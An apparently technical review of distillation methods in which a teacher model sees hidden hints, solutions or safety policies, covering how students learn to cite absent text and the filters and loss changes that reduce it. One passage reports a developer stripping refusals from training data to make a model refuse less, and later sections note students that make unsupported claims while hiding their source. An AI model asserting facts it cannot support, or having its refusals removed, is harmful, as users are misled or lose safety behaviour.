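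*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* describes a softer constraint that has no cut-off. It trains the teacher as well as the student, and the teacher's objective is

E[R] − β · D_KL( teacher ‖ student )

where R is the reward for completing the task and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the student held fixed, the ideal teacher gives each response a probability proportional to the student's probability times exp(R/β). If two responses earn the same reward, the teacher prefers one over the other exactly as much as the student does. A citation that contributes nothing to the task should therefore become as rare in the teacher as in the student, but one that helps the teacher succeed can survive. How well this works in practice is uncertain, since words such as "hint" became more frequent during training when the model had the hidden information.

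### Keeping the hidden text from the writer

A teacher can't mention a hidden text if it isn't given one, and for maths the text may matter less than its use suggests. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to answer without its thinking mode, using a teacher that had thinking switched on. Average accuracy on three maths competitions rose from 21.8% to 50.8% when the teacher had the right solution, to 52.1% when it had the solution to a different problem, and to 55.7% when it had no solution. For a smaller Qwen3 model, accuracy was lower with no solution (34.4%) than with the right one (45.8%), but the solution to a different problem worked as well as the right one (46.1%).

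Even a teacher without a hidden solution can pass on signs of a context the student doesn't have. After training with such a teacher, the 14B student wrote the marker that closes a thinking section in 67.7% of its answers, although it had not opened one. It never did so before training. Thinking was switched on in the teacher's template but off in the student's. No instruction about hints would have removed that difference.

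A safety policy is harder to leave out because the student needs to learn its content. One option is to show it only to a judge. Chen and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, with another model scoring each proposal against the hidden criteria. The model that wrote the proposals never saw the criteria, and it met 24.6% of them on the benchmark, compared with 16.3% for self-distillation. The pharmacy could have a judge read its policy and reward answers that follow it. This works only if the model sometimes gives a good answer without help. On Wu and colleagues' 197 problems, the model had no correct attempts to reward.

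## Finding the references in training data and in the trained student

Precautions taken with the teacher do not remove every reference. Wu and colleagues filtered their teacher's text token by token, but GPT-5.6 still found mentions of a hint that their phrase list had missed. A team can clean the collected answers again before training on them by searching for suspicious phrases, having a model check the matches against what the student will see, and deleting or rewriting the answers that fail.

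### Phrase filters since 2023

One early search was for the standard phrases ChatGPT used to describe itself. The project described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) asked contributors to write chat messages themselves, but some pasted in ChatGPT's answers. The organisers searched for text such as "as a large language model" or "knowledge cutoff after September 2021" and removed the messages that contained it. They warned that this would not catch everything.

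Other developers trained models on ShareGPT data, which consists of conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. In *sharegpt dataset*, a post on a model-sharing site, winglian asked for a version of one such model trained on a cleaned copy of the data, with fewer "as an AI model" responses. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford adapted a cleaning script from Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ShareGPT data, to the training data of another model, WizardLM. He wanted a model that refused less, so he removed refusals and answers he considered biased, along with any false statements they contained about the model's origins.

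Search results depend heavily on the exact phrase. Hartford prints one refusal from ChatGPT that includes "As an AI developed by OpenAI, I am programmed to follow ethical guidelines" and another from WizardLM's training data that begins "As an AI assistant". A search for "OpenAI" finds only the ChatGPT refusal, and a search for "As an AI language model" finds neither. The mention of guidelines is a fair description of ChatGPT, but a student that copied it might have no guidelines and no connection with OpenAI.

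### What recent recipes remove

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and filtering scripts for its Olmo models, which learn partly from other developers' models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team removes references to cutoff dates, so that the model is less likely to make up facts about itself, and any text in a prompt or answer that ties the data to a particular model. It also reports that keeping a model's identity straight after so much distillation "takes a meaningful amount of data work and system prompt design". Each filtering stage removed 0–1% of most datasets.

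As stated, this rule covers dates and model names, but not policies, guidelines or system prompts. A trace containing "the policy says" would pass unless it also named a model or a date. Another filter may remove some of these traces by accident. The team used safety labels to drop unsafe exchanges from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, which removed 48% of one batch. Refusals that cite a policy are probably common among the unsafe exchanges.

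*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a recipe for training command-line agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The filters include "removing identity leaks" and discarding responses that contain Chinese characters.

The most relevant recent case is LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model whose teacher was gpt-oss-120b, which often cites policies from memory. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the team filtered the teacher's output by removing badly formatted samples, then samples with questions about the model itself, and then any sample that scored below 5 out of 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance or overall quality.

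None of these filters checks for references to a policy. The larger gpt-oss model cited its rule about long outputs when a user asked for a fantasy story, so a filter for questions about the model would not have removed that trace. The quality scores might have caught it, but gpt-oss-120b also assigned those scores, and it may not penalize its own way of reasoning. The risk is probably greatest in a set of safety questions where the team kept the original answers and had gpt-oss write only the reasoning. The team repeated these samples 16 times in the training mix.

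For identity, the team also trained the model on examples that teach it to read its context. It wrote 80 questions about the model's name, its developer, the current date and its knowledge cutoff, and generated answers at three levels of reasoning effort. It then replaced the names with fictitious ones and the dates with random ones. Memorising answers doesn't help, because the right answer is whatever the system prompt gives. A team could add similar questions about policies, including some where the context contains no policy and the answer says so.

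### Errors in both directions

Filtering with a word list removes some good answers. A list that includes "guidelines" would match "Clinical guidelines recommend a lower starting dose for older patients", but that sentence refers to published documents, and a pharmacy's assistant should be able to write it. Chen and colleagues similarly had to discount matches on ordinary academic uses of "criterion". A list also misses references in unexpected wording, such as "as I was told" or "I've been asked to keep this short".

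*Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives a sense of how many false alarms a list of blocked terms can produce, although its filters targeted dangerous knowledge and were deliberately broad. In the last phase of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Having a classifier review the matches reduced this to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the matched documents.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) shows that a narrow list of search strings can miss references to private context. Its researchers trained agents using a reviewer that had a private context and could accept or replace the command a student proposed. The reviewer's reasoning sometimes described the proposal as someone else's, which would make no sense coming from the student. The researchers dropped no runs after searching for strings that could appear only in the private review. A broader search for the reviewer's point of view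 matched 2.6% to 11.1% of the replacements, depending on the task. In an audit, 1.5% of evaluations flagged reasoning that briefly referred to the student's draft.

### A judge with the student's context

Whether a phrase refers to absent text depends on the context. "According to the report" is correct if the user pasted in a report. A model that judges the matches therefore needs the context the student will have, including any system prompt, rather than the teacher's context. A judge given the teacher's hidden policy would rate "The policy says" as accurate. The judge in deliberative alignment is given the policy because it checks whether answers comply with it.

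*EDEN* (2024), which describes a chatbot for people learning English, used a judge that could not see the hidden text. ChatGPT had written practice dialogues between two people with assigned personas. One speaker would sometimes ask whether the other missed Brazil, although the other had never mentioned being Brazilian. The researchers gave ChatGPT only the dialogue and asked whether the speaker made assumptions about the other "without the user bringing it up first". If ChatGPT answered yes, they dropped the dialogue.

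A prompt from *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) could be adapted for the cleaning pass. In the original, Claude 4 Sonnet receives a system prompt, a user prompt and a reasoning trace, and gives a one-word verdict on whether the trace reasons about how the two prompts relate. In the adapted version, the question would be whether the trace cites an instruction, policy or source that appears in neither prompt.

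Sending only the phrase matches to the judge saves money, but references with wording that isn't on the list, such as "as I was told", then never reach the judge. The team should also send it a random sample of the answers that matched no phrase. If the judge finds references there, the team can add their wording to the list and estimate how many others the list missed.

### Deleting, rewriting or masking

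Deleting answers that cite a policy is simple, but many of them are refusals, so the student learns from fewer refusals. Hartford wanted that result, but the pharmacy doesn't, because an answer like "The policy says I can't recommend a dose, so please ask your pharmacist" contains the advice it wants to teach.

Some unwanted text is easy to cut. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a model generating training data kept adding phrases such as "Here's a Reddit-style post", despite instructions not to. The researchers used pattern matching to remove these from the beginning and end of each text and kept the rest.

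A reference in the middle of a sentence needs more careful rewriting. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that about 15% of the GPT-4 answers in one dataset contained phrases such as "a language model" or "my knowledge update". The researchers used a list of patterns to find possible cases, checked each one by hand and rewrote the answers without changing their meaning. They did this only for a version of the dataset written in simpler sentences, where the phrases were easier to find and remove.

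Reasoning traces are harder still, because later steps can depend on the reference. For example, deleting only the remark about the reference solution from Yang and colleagues' statistics trace would leave "Let me re-examine" unexplained.

*Harness-Zero* kept the runs with faulty reasoning but excluded that reasoning from the training loss. The reasoning is still in the student's context when it learns the command that follows, but the student is not trained to write such reasoning.

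### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 20 of 100 samples contain references and a filter catches 18 of them. After deletion, 82 samples remain, and 2 of them, or 2.4%, still contain a reference. In general, if a share p of the samples contain references and the filter catches a share s of those, the remaining share is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

This assumes that the filter removes no clean samples. If it also deletes 8 of the 80 clean ones, the share rises to 2 in 74, or 2.7%. Successfully rewriting the 18 samples instead of deleting them would leave 2 in 100.

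The ideal student from the earlier derivation would then make such references in about 2.4% of its answers to similar questions. To reduce this to 0.1%, the filter would have to catch 99.6% of the references. Adding a second filter that catches 90% of the remaining references would lower the rate to about 0.25%, but it would have to detect wording that the first one misses, so a second word list with the same gaps would help little.

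As in the earlier half-and-half example, the average can be much lower than the rate for one topic. If only 10 samples are about medicines and both missed samples are among them, the rate for that topic is 20%.

It is also uncertain how closely the student's behaviour follows the share of these references in the data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on broad behaviours. Removing the top 10% or 25% did not change those behaviours significantly more than removing documents at random. Filtering should work better for a set phrase, which is easier to trace to its source than a broad behaviour, but the team still has to test the student.

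### The leakage study by Penaloza and colleagues

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, counted references in a model that had the hidden text and in the student without it. Their models used tools to look up and change orders in simulated customer service for a shop. The hidden text came from a stronger model's successful attempt at the same task. It was the list of tools that model had called, the same list with the inputs to each call, or a short hint summarising the attempt.

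The researchers put this text between tags labelled "Secret information" and told the model never to mention it. One version of the prompt warned the model that it would be penalised for doing so. They found that this did not work. In a trace they print from a travel-planning task, the model still mentioned the hints when it wrote, "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically".

To count the references, they searched each of the model's messages for these terms:

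- "privileged information", "privileged info", "priv info" and "privileged"
- "secret information", "secret info" and "secret"
- "correct tool calls"
- "hint" and "hints"

An attempt counted as leaking if it contained any match. In some runs, each match also reduced the reward by 0.1.

In attempts sampled with the hidden text, the share that leaked rose during training for all three kinds of text. It was highest with the list of tools, rose more moderately when the list included the inputs, and started lower with hints. The penalty reduced leakage only modestly and did not noticeably change task performance. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, so if a success received the full point, one that mentioned a hint once still received 0.9, far more than a failure with no mention.

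The student was Qwen3-8B without the hidden text. The share of its attempts that contained the listed words did not meaningfully increase over 300 training steps.

This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and a short list of words, which would miss a phrase like "Following the earlier successful run". The researchers also kept the penalty in their final experiments, so the penalty may have helped keep the student's rate low.

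### Why other students do cite absent text

Yang and colleagues got a different result with maths problems. They compared standard on-policy self-distillation with two restricted versions, one using only the teacher's most probable token at each position and the other using only the student's. References to the solution increased in all three, but least in the version using only the student's most probable token.

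The training method probably explains part of the difference. Ordinary distillation pulls the student towards whatever tokens the teacher favours. In the main method of Penaloza and colleagues, the student learns from the teacher's attempts by reinforcement learning, and the update for each token depends on the ratio

ρ = student's probability / teacher's probability

If the teacher begins an answer with "Per my guidelines" 20% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time, ρ is 0.005. Even a successful attempt then does very little to make the phrase more likely. The method also subtracts the KL divergence between teacher and student from the reward. This divergence was very high for tokens such as "hint", so attempts that contain them tend to get a lower reward.

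The task may matter too. The customer service prompt tells the model to be "very brief in the reasoning", and most of its output is tool calls and replies to customers. A long solution to a maths problem gives a student many more chances to mention a reference solution.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that what a student copies can depend on the kind of hidden text and on whether the teacher is updated during training. In one task, the model had to calculate in base 9. With a full reference answer in its context, the original teacher wrote 18% of its calculations in base 9, and a student trained with a fixed teacher wrote 7%. When the teacher's weights gradually followed the student's, the student's share rose to 89% at one setting and 100% at the fastest. When the hidden text contained only the final result, the share stayed below 4% at every setting, because the teacher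 had no base-9 working to imitate and wrote almost none itself.

These counts are of calculations rather than references, but they show that a student can far exceed its original teacher if the teacher changes along with it. This would fit the steady rise that Yang and colleagues saw, if their teacher copied the student's weights every ten steps. It doesn't explain the result from Penaloza and colleagues. Their teacher and student shared all their weights throughout, so on that basis alone one would expect the student to cite the hidden text more.

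### Testing a trained student

A test should start from a context that contains no policy, hint or reference solution, and testers can confirm this by reading the rendered prompt, since a chat template may add text of its own. LLM-jp-4's template, for example, always adds the model's name, its developer, a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level, so the model would be correct if it wrote that its system prompt gives today's date.

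The team then asks the student the same questions before and after distillation. This comparison matters most for references to policies, since a model like gpt-oss may cite policies before any further training. The questions should include topics that the hidden policy covered and topics that it didn't. The team should count references in the reasoning separately from those in the answer, and the judge should not know which model wrote each response.

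A comparison over time still can't show that the hidden prompt caused a change. For that, the team needs a control student, trained on the same questions for the same number of steps by a teacher without the hidden prompt. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) uses this kind of control to measure how much a reference solution adds to a student's performance, and it is just as useful for counting references. Adhinarta and colleagues found that a student could pick up a stray thinking marker from a teacher that had no hidden solution. Anyone who only compared the student before and after training would have attributed such a change to the hidden text.

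The number of answers determines how low a rate the test can rule out. If n independent answers contain no references, the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. None in 300 puts the rate below about 1%, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A test with only 30 answers would miss the 2.4% rate from the filter example nearly half the time.

Comparing two students takes more answers. Suppose the trained student refers to a policy in 9 of 300 answers and the control does so in 3 of 300. The difference is 2 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.2, so there may be no real difference. With the same rates in 1,000 answers each, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2.

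To find out whether a student recalls the policy or invents one, the team can plant a distinctive detail in the hidden prompt. For example, the pharmacy could tell its teacher to send questions about doses to extension 4417. A student that later gives that extension has recalled the policy, while one that gives a different extension has probably made it up. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar check, for which the researchers included three facts about the model's identity in its training answers, including its name, Cato. They abandoned the check, but the facts are still in the released data.

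### From hints to safety policies

The test works equally well for hints and policies, but rates measured with hints may not hold for policies. A hint usually changes with every task, while a safety policy can stay the same for thousands of examples, so the student has far more chances to memorise the policy's contents and the phrases that introduce it. Finding that a student rarely refers to hints is therefore weak evidence that a student trained on a policy won't cite it.

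References to policies are also harder to search for. "Hint" is an unusual word in a conversation about returning a yoga mat, so most matches are likely to be real references, but "policy" is an ordinary word there. The student in Penaloza and colleagues' experiment could properly mention a policy, because its system prompt was headed "Retail agent policy" and told it to always follow the policy. Their list leaves out the word, so their results don't cover references to policies.

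Some developers want their models to cite safety policies, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment, but nobody wants a model to cite a hint it doesn't have. A judge may therefore reward references to a policy, while a team working with hints would penalise similar references to a hint.

The data from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* would allow a direct comparison of how often a single student refers to two kinds of hidden text. When the teacher wrote the answers used to train the student, its system prompt contained a constitution, a document of general principles, and each request had a tag naming the category of harm. The constitution resembles a safety policy, while the tag is closer to a hint because it varies from one request to the next.

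## Changing the training loss so that the student does not learn the references

Filtering can only remove references from finished answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes new answers at every step, and it can learn a reference from the teacher's probabilities even when the phrase never appears in the answer. Several teams have therefore changed the loss so that training ignores certain tokens or makes them less likely.

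### Skipping the first few tokens

The simplest change comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, whose student began some answers with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...". Both phrases are natural responses to the teacher's prompt, which contains the question, then "This is an example for a response to the question:", then an expert's demonstration, and finally "Now answer with a response of your own, including the thinking process:". To teach the student new facts, they also showed the teacher a Wikipedia article.

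The student's loss is the on-policy reverse KL that Ye and colleagues used, summed over the answer but without its first k tokens:

L(θ) = E over y drawn from π_θ( · | x), of Σ_{t>k} D_KL( π_θ( · | x, y_<t) ‖ π( · | x, c, y_<t) )

Here x is the question, y is the student's answer and c is the extra input the teacher sees. In practice, forward KL worked best. The loss leaves out the first few tokens to keep the student from learning the openings.

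Shenfeld and colleagues write that this suppressed the phrases without harming accuracy. They do not report how often the phrases appeared with or without the change, and they do not give k in the text or in the tables of training settings. They call the change a heuristic and consider a principled solution an open problem.

Developers who reproduce the method may leave out the remedy and train a student that uses the phrases. Hugging Face's *SDFT*, the documentation for a public implementation, lists an option to skip initial tokens, but by default it skips none. The example command doesn't set the option, and it has the teacher write the training answers, which makes the phrases more likely to appear in them. Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a guide to another implementation, doesn't list such an option among its key parameters.

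Skipping tokens in the loss suits openings because the student's first word determines whether it opens with "Based on the text". If no training signal favours "Based" at that position, the student will usually begin as it did before. The loss skips the position whatever the student wrote there, so the higher probability the teacher gives to "Based" has no direct effect. Training on later tokens can still make the student more likely to open with "Based", because it changes the same weights.

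Changing the loss only on the first sentence does not prevent references later in the answer. In Yang and colleagues' statistics example, the remark about the reference solution came after a calculation. Suppose a teacher begins 1% of its sentences with such a remark, and the student learns to do the same in every sentence except the first. About 32% of 40-sentence answers would still contain at least one such remark (1 − 0.99³⁹).

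Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, whose responses averaged 4,180 tokens after training. The first few tokens of such a response belong to the reasoning trace, so the mask doesn't cover the start of the answer. A team could also exclude the first few tokens of the answer from the loss.

The first tokens may matter most for a safety policy. The pharmacy's student chooses between "You can take" and "I can't recommend" in its first few words, and masking those words would remove the direct training signal for that choice. The teacher would still score the rest of the response, so the student might learn to correct itself after a bad start. Shenfeld and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, but they tested science and medical questions, tool calls and recent events, where the student rarely needs to refuse.

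### Penalising copied text

Li and colleagues select tokens by their content instead of their position. Their student answers questions about photographs of a scene, and the teacher also sees a summary of how an agent measured that scene with code. Although the teacher's prompt includes the instruction "do not copy or cite the trace itself", 82.7% of the student's answers after standard distillation still contained at least one word that the researchers treat as a sign of leakage.

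Their method, SpatialOPSD, starts by listing every run of four tokens that occurs in the question and hidden text together but not in the question alone:

G = N₄(x, I) \ N₄(x)

Here I is the hidden text and N₄ is the set of four-token runs. The method flags a run in the student's answer if it belongs to G or has already occurred in the same answer. It flags repeats because the teacher tends to give them high probability once the student has begun to loop. Adjacent flagged tokens form a span, and the method ignores spans shorter than 32 tokens. The marker m_t is 1 for tokens in the remaining spans and 0 for all others.

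Distillation then uses only the unmarked tokens:

L_distill = (1/N) Σ_t (1 − m_t) · D_KL( student_t ‖ teacher_t )

where N is the number of unmarked tokens. A second term, called an unlikelihood penalty, applies to the marked ones:

L_rep = (1/M) Σ_t m_t · [ −log(1 − p_t) ]

M is the number of marked tokens, and p_t is the probability that the student gave to the token it wrote. The term in square brackets is about 0.1 when p_t is 0.1 and about 4.6 when p_t is 0.99, so the penalty falls mainly on tokens to which the student gave a high probability. A cap keeps the term finite as p_t approaches 1. The full loss is L_distill + λ · L_rep, with λ normally set to 0.1.

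The table gives accuracy as the average over two benchmarks. The untrained model scored 45.9%.

| Training | Shortest span | λ | Accuracy | Answers with a leakage word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | – | – | 50.7% | 82.7% |
| Mask only | 32 | 0 | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| Penalty only | 32 | 0.10 | 51.5% | 6.7% |
| Both | 32 | 0.05 | 52.4% | 36.0% |
| Both | 32 | 0.10 | 51.9% | 9.1% |
| Both | 32 | 0.15 | 50.6% | 0.8% |
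| Both | 4 | 0.10 | 51.5% | 75.9% |
| Both | 8 | 0.10 | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| Both | 16 | 0.10 | 51.7% | 24.0% |
| Both | 64 | 0.10 | 51.8% | 59.3% |

Masking alone did little, probably because the loss also affects the probabilities of words that the student didn't write. At each position, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for the student's 100 most likely tokens. If the student wrote an ordinary word, the position usually isn't masked, so training still makes "tool" more likely there if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Skipping the first tokens avoids this problem because it drops those positions from the loss in every answer.

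The penalty pushes in the opposite direction whenever the student writes a marked span. Penaloza and colleagues' keyword penalty had only a modest effect, perhaps because it reduced the reward for a whole attempt instead of acting on individual tokens, as this one does.

#### Why the rule misses short citations

A phrase such as "according to the tool trace" is only about six tokens long, so a 32-token minimum excludes it unless the text around it is also copied or repeated. Lowering the minimum to four tokens raised leakage to 75.9%. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but the reason may be that L_rep is an average. If ordinary overlaps raise the number of marked tokens from 40 to 400, each token's share of the penalty falls tenfold. With a minimum of 64, too few spans may qualify.

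Comparison with the hidden text is also a poor way to find citations, because a citation names the text, and that name often appears only in the surrounding prompt. Li and colleagues introduce the summary to the teacher as "an execution trace from a vision-tool-augmented agent", words that aren't in the summary itself. A reference solution likewise seldom contains the words "the reference solution". So probably either most of the leakage words that disappeared were inside longer passages that imitated the agent's notes, or the student learned to avoid that whole style of writing.

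The formulas would work equally well if m_t were set another way, such as by having a judge mark citing phrases of any length. The mask would still miss the positions where the student wrote something other than a citing phrase, so the penalty would have to outweigh the teacher's influence there. A team could also edit the teacher's probabilities, as Wu and colleagues' filter does.

Applying the existing rule to a policy could do harm. If the pharmacy's policy included a 50-word safety warning for the assistant to repeat exactly, SpatialOPSD would train the student not to give it.

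#### What the leakage figure counts

Li and colleagues count an answer as leaking if it contains "agent", "trace" or "tool", including plurals and possessives. They acknowledge that this includes ordinary phrases such as "tool cabinet" and "trace the path". They report no rate for the untrained model, so some of the 82.7%, and some of the 9.1% that remained, may come from ordinary uses of these words.

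The word "trace" is a particular problem because the questions often ask how a camera moved. In a separate analysis of how training changed the student's reasoning, Li and colleagues count "trace" as a sign that the student is tracking the camera, and signs of camera tracking became more common after training with SpatialOPSD. Every version answered the same kinds of questions, so the differences between rows of the table are still informative, but the figures are not rates of false citations.

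The word list also misses references such as "the measurements show". In one of the paper's examples, the agent's code finds that the camera moved 0.377 to the left and 0.428 forward. A student that wrote "the camera moved 0.38 left and 0.43 forward" would not count as leaking, although it has no tool for measuring either distance.

### Limiting what the teacher can change

Yang and colleagues responded to leakage by giving the teacher a smaller role. In their method, RLSD, a check of the final answer determines whether training makes the student's tokens more or less likely, and the teacher affects only the size of the change. *CEPO* (2026) gives the formula. For a token to which the teacher assigns probability P_T and the student P_S, the weight is

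w = exp( sign(A) · log(P_T / P_S) )

and the update uses

Â = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ]

The advantage A is positive for answers that did better than the student's other answers and negative for those that did worse. The clip function keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and λ here sets how much influence the teacher has. *CEPO* treats leakage as resolved because the correctness check now determines the direction of the update.

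A small bias towards citations remains, though it is much weaker than in standard distillation. Suppose that the teacher uses a phrase in 20% of answers and the student in 0.1%, that the phrase is a single token, and that λ is 1 and ε is 0.2. In a correct answer, with A = 1, the clipped weight is 1.2, so training favours the phrase slightly more than ordinary reinforcement learning would. In a wrong answer, with A = −1, the weight is 0.8, so training discourages it slightly less. If the phrase is equally common in correct and wrong answers, the weight times A averages +0.2 instead of zero. The bias applies only when the student writes the phrase, and it disappears once the student uses the phrase as often as the teacher.

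#### Training on a handful of tokens

Another option is to compute the loss on only a few chosen tokens. Feng and Vaid (2026), in *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation*, taught Qwen3-4B to write "pinapple" for "pineapple" in answers about tropical food. The teacher's prompt asked it to mention pineapple and misspell the word. In each answer, they found the 20 positions where teacher and student disagreed most, and a judge that saw both prompts chose at most five of them to include in the loss.

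Without this selection, much of the signal concerned other things. At the start of one answer, for example, the teacher preferred "Absolutely" to "That". An opening such as "Based on the text" would produce a large disagreement between teacher and student, and a judge could leave it out. But Feng and Vaid asked their judge for the tokens most relevant to making the student behave like the teacher, so it is uncertain whether a judge would leave out such an opening without being told to.

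Questions that had nothing to do with food tested how far the hidden request had spread. After 300 steps, the student trained with the standard method mentioned the fruit in 7% of its answers. When that student replaced the teacher and training continued for 30 more steps, the rate rose to 35%. With the judge's selection, it rose from zero to 6.5%. These rates count mentions of the hidden prompt's content, not references to the prompt itself, but they show how quickly an unwanted habit can grow when the teacher learns it from the student.

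Keeping the teacher's weights fixed prevents that growth and may do little harm to performance. In tests by Thinking Machines, a fixed teacher raised accuracy on tool use by about one percentage point in one comparison and lowered it by about the same amount in the other. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a fixed teacher consistently did worse than one whose weights slowly followed the student's.

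#### Remedies aimed at the contents

Some methods try to keep the student from learning the contents of a particular solution. *MASS* (2026) divides the reference solution into spans, hides a random selection of them, and scores the student's answer under at least two of the resulting versions. A preference that depends on one span should change when that span is hidden, but a preference for the phrase "the reference solution says" would probably remain, since each version is still a reference solution.

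Robert and Qader list four more remedies for leakage but report no counts of references to the hidden text for any of them. One remedy starts with the probabilities of a teacher that sees only the first half of a solution and moves them 60% of the way toward those of a teacher that sees the whole solution. If both teachers write "the reference solution" 20% of the time, the mixture does too: 0.2 + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.2. Another remedy ignores the teacher wherever its probabilities differ too much from the student's. This might well suppress references to the hidden text, because the teacher and student differ sharply on those, but it would have to be tested.

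### Dependence without the citation

A student can stop mentioning a reference solution and still reason as if it had read one. If training had suppressed only the mention of the reference solution in Yang and colleagues' statistics example, the student might have written "There are nine prices." The claim would be just as unfounded, and readers would have less reason to doubt it.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a teacher that stopped citing its hidden material, but its output overlapped with the reference text more than before. Li and colleagues give one encouraging example, in which the standard student cited nonexistent tool results while the SpatialOPSD student reasoned from depth and relative position in the images. Because this is a single comparison and their penalty acts on copied wording, it doesn't show that dependence fell in general.

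High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage either. The most accurate version in the paper's table used only the mask, and 73.6% of its answers contained a leakage word. Adding the penalty cut that to 9.1% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The student may have lost some useful guidance along with the words, or the drop in accuracy may be noise.

#### Measuring what remains

The most direct test is to count specific claims that the student's context can't support. A judge given the same question and images as the student would look for values, measurements and intermediate results that the student neither received nor derived. It would flag the nine prices and the 0.38 of camera movement, whether or not the student mentioned a source. Counting these claims separately from citations would show whether a remedy removed both or only the citations. On new problems, Wu and colleagues' measure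 of how much a trace helps the model recite the reference solution could serve as an automatic check that uses fewer resources.

Unsupported claims are only one sign of dependence. Shen and colleagues found that the training signal also discourages words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student may stop checking its work. Robert and Qader describe studies that looked for this loss of hesitation and its effects on unfamiliar problems. They also cite an experiment in which Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by self-distillation. The model became slightly more reliable, with the share of problems it solved in one attempt rising from 71.9% to 73.4%. But it had fewer ways of reaching an answer, and the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

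A search for "the reference solution" would not reveal any of this. Neither would entropy, a common measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The self-distilled model had higher entropy than a model trained by reinforcement learning, even though its solutions were less varied.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's reasoning without any teacher, so a fall in hesitation or variety does not by itself prove that the student depends on hidden information. To test for that dependence, a team would again need a control student whose teacher was not given the solution.

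A team could also test whether the student remembers a particular text. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. Each example is a question with a reference answer that only the teacher saw. A successful attack would reveal something about the student's training even if the student never cited anything. To show that the student had learned from the reference answer and not just the question, a team could train two students on the same questions with different reference answers and check whether the students can be told apart.

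#### When dependence is the goal

Whether the student's remaining dependence on the teacher's text is a fault depends on why the teacher was given that text. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher articles about disasters in 2025 because they wanted the student to learn what the articles said. After training, the student answered 89% of questions about the articles fully correctly, compared with none before. "Based on the text..." was false because the student had no text, but the student was meant to have the knowledge, so removing only the phrase was the right fix.

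The pharmacy likewise wants the student to keep sending questions about doses to a pharmacist after it stops writing "The policy says". But without the citation, staff would find it harder to trace a rule that the student learned incorrectly or that is out of date, so they should compare the student's answers with the current policy.
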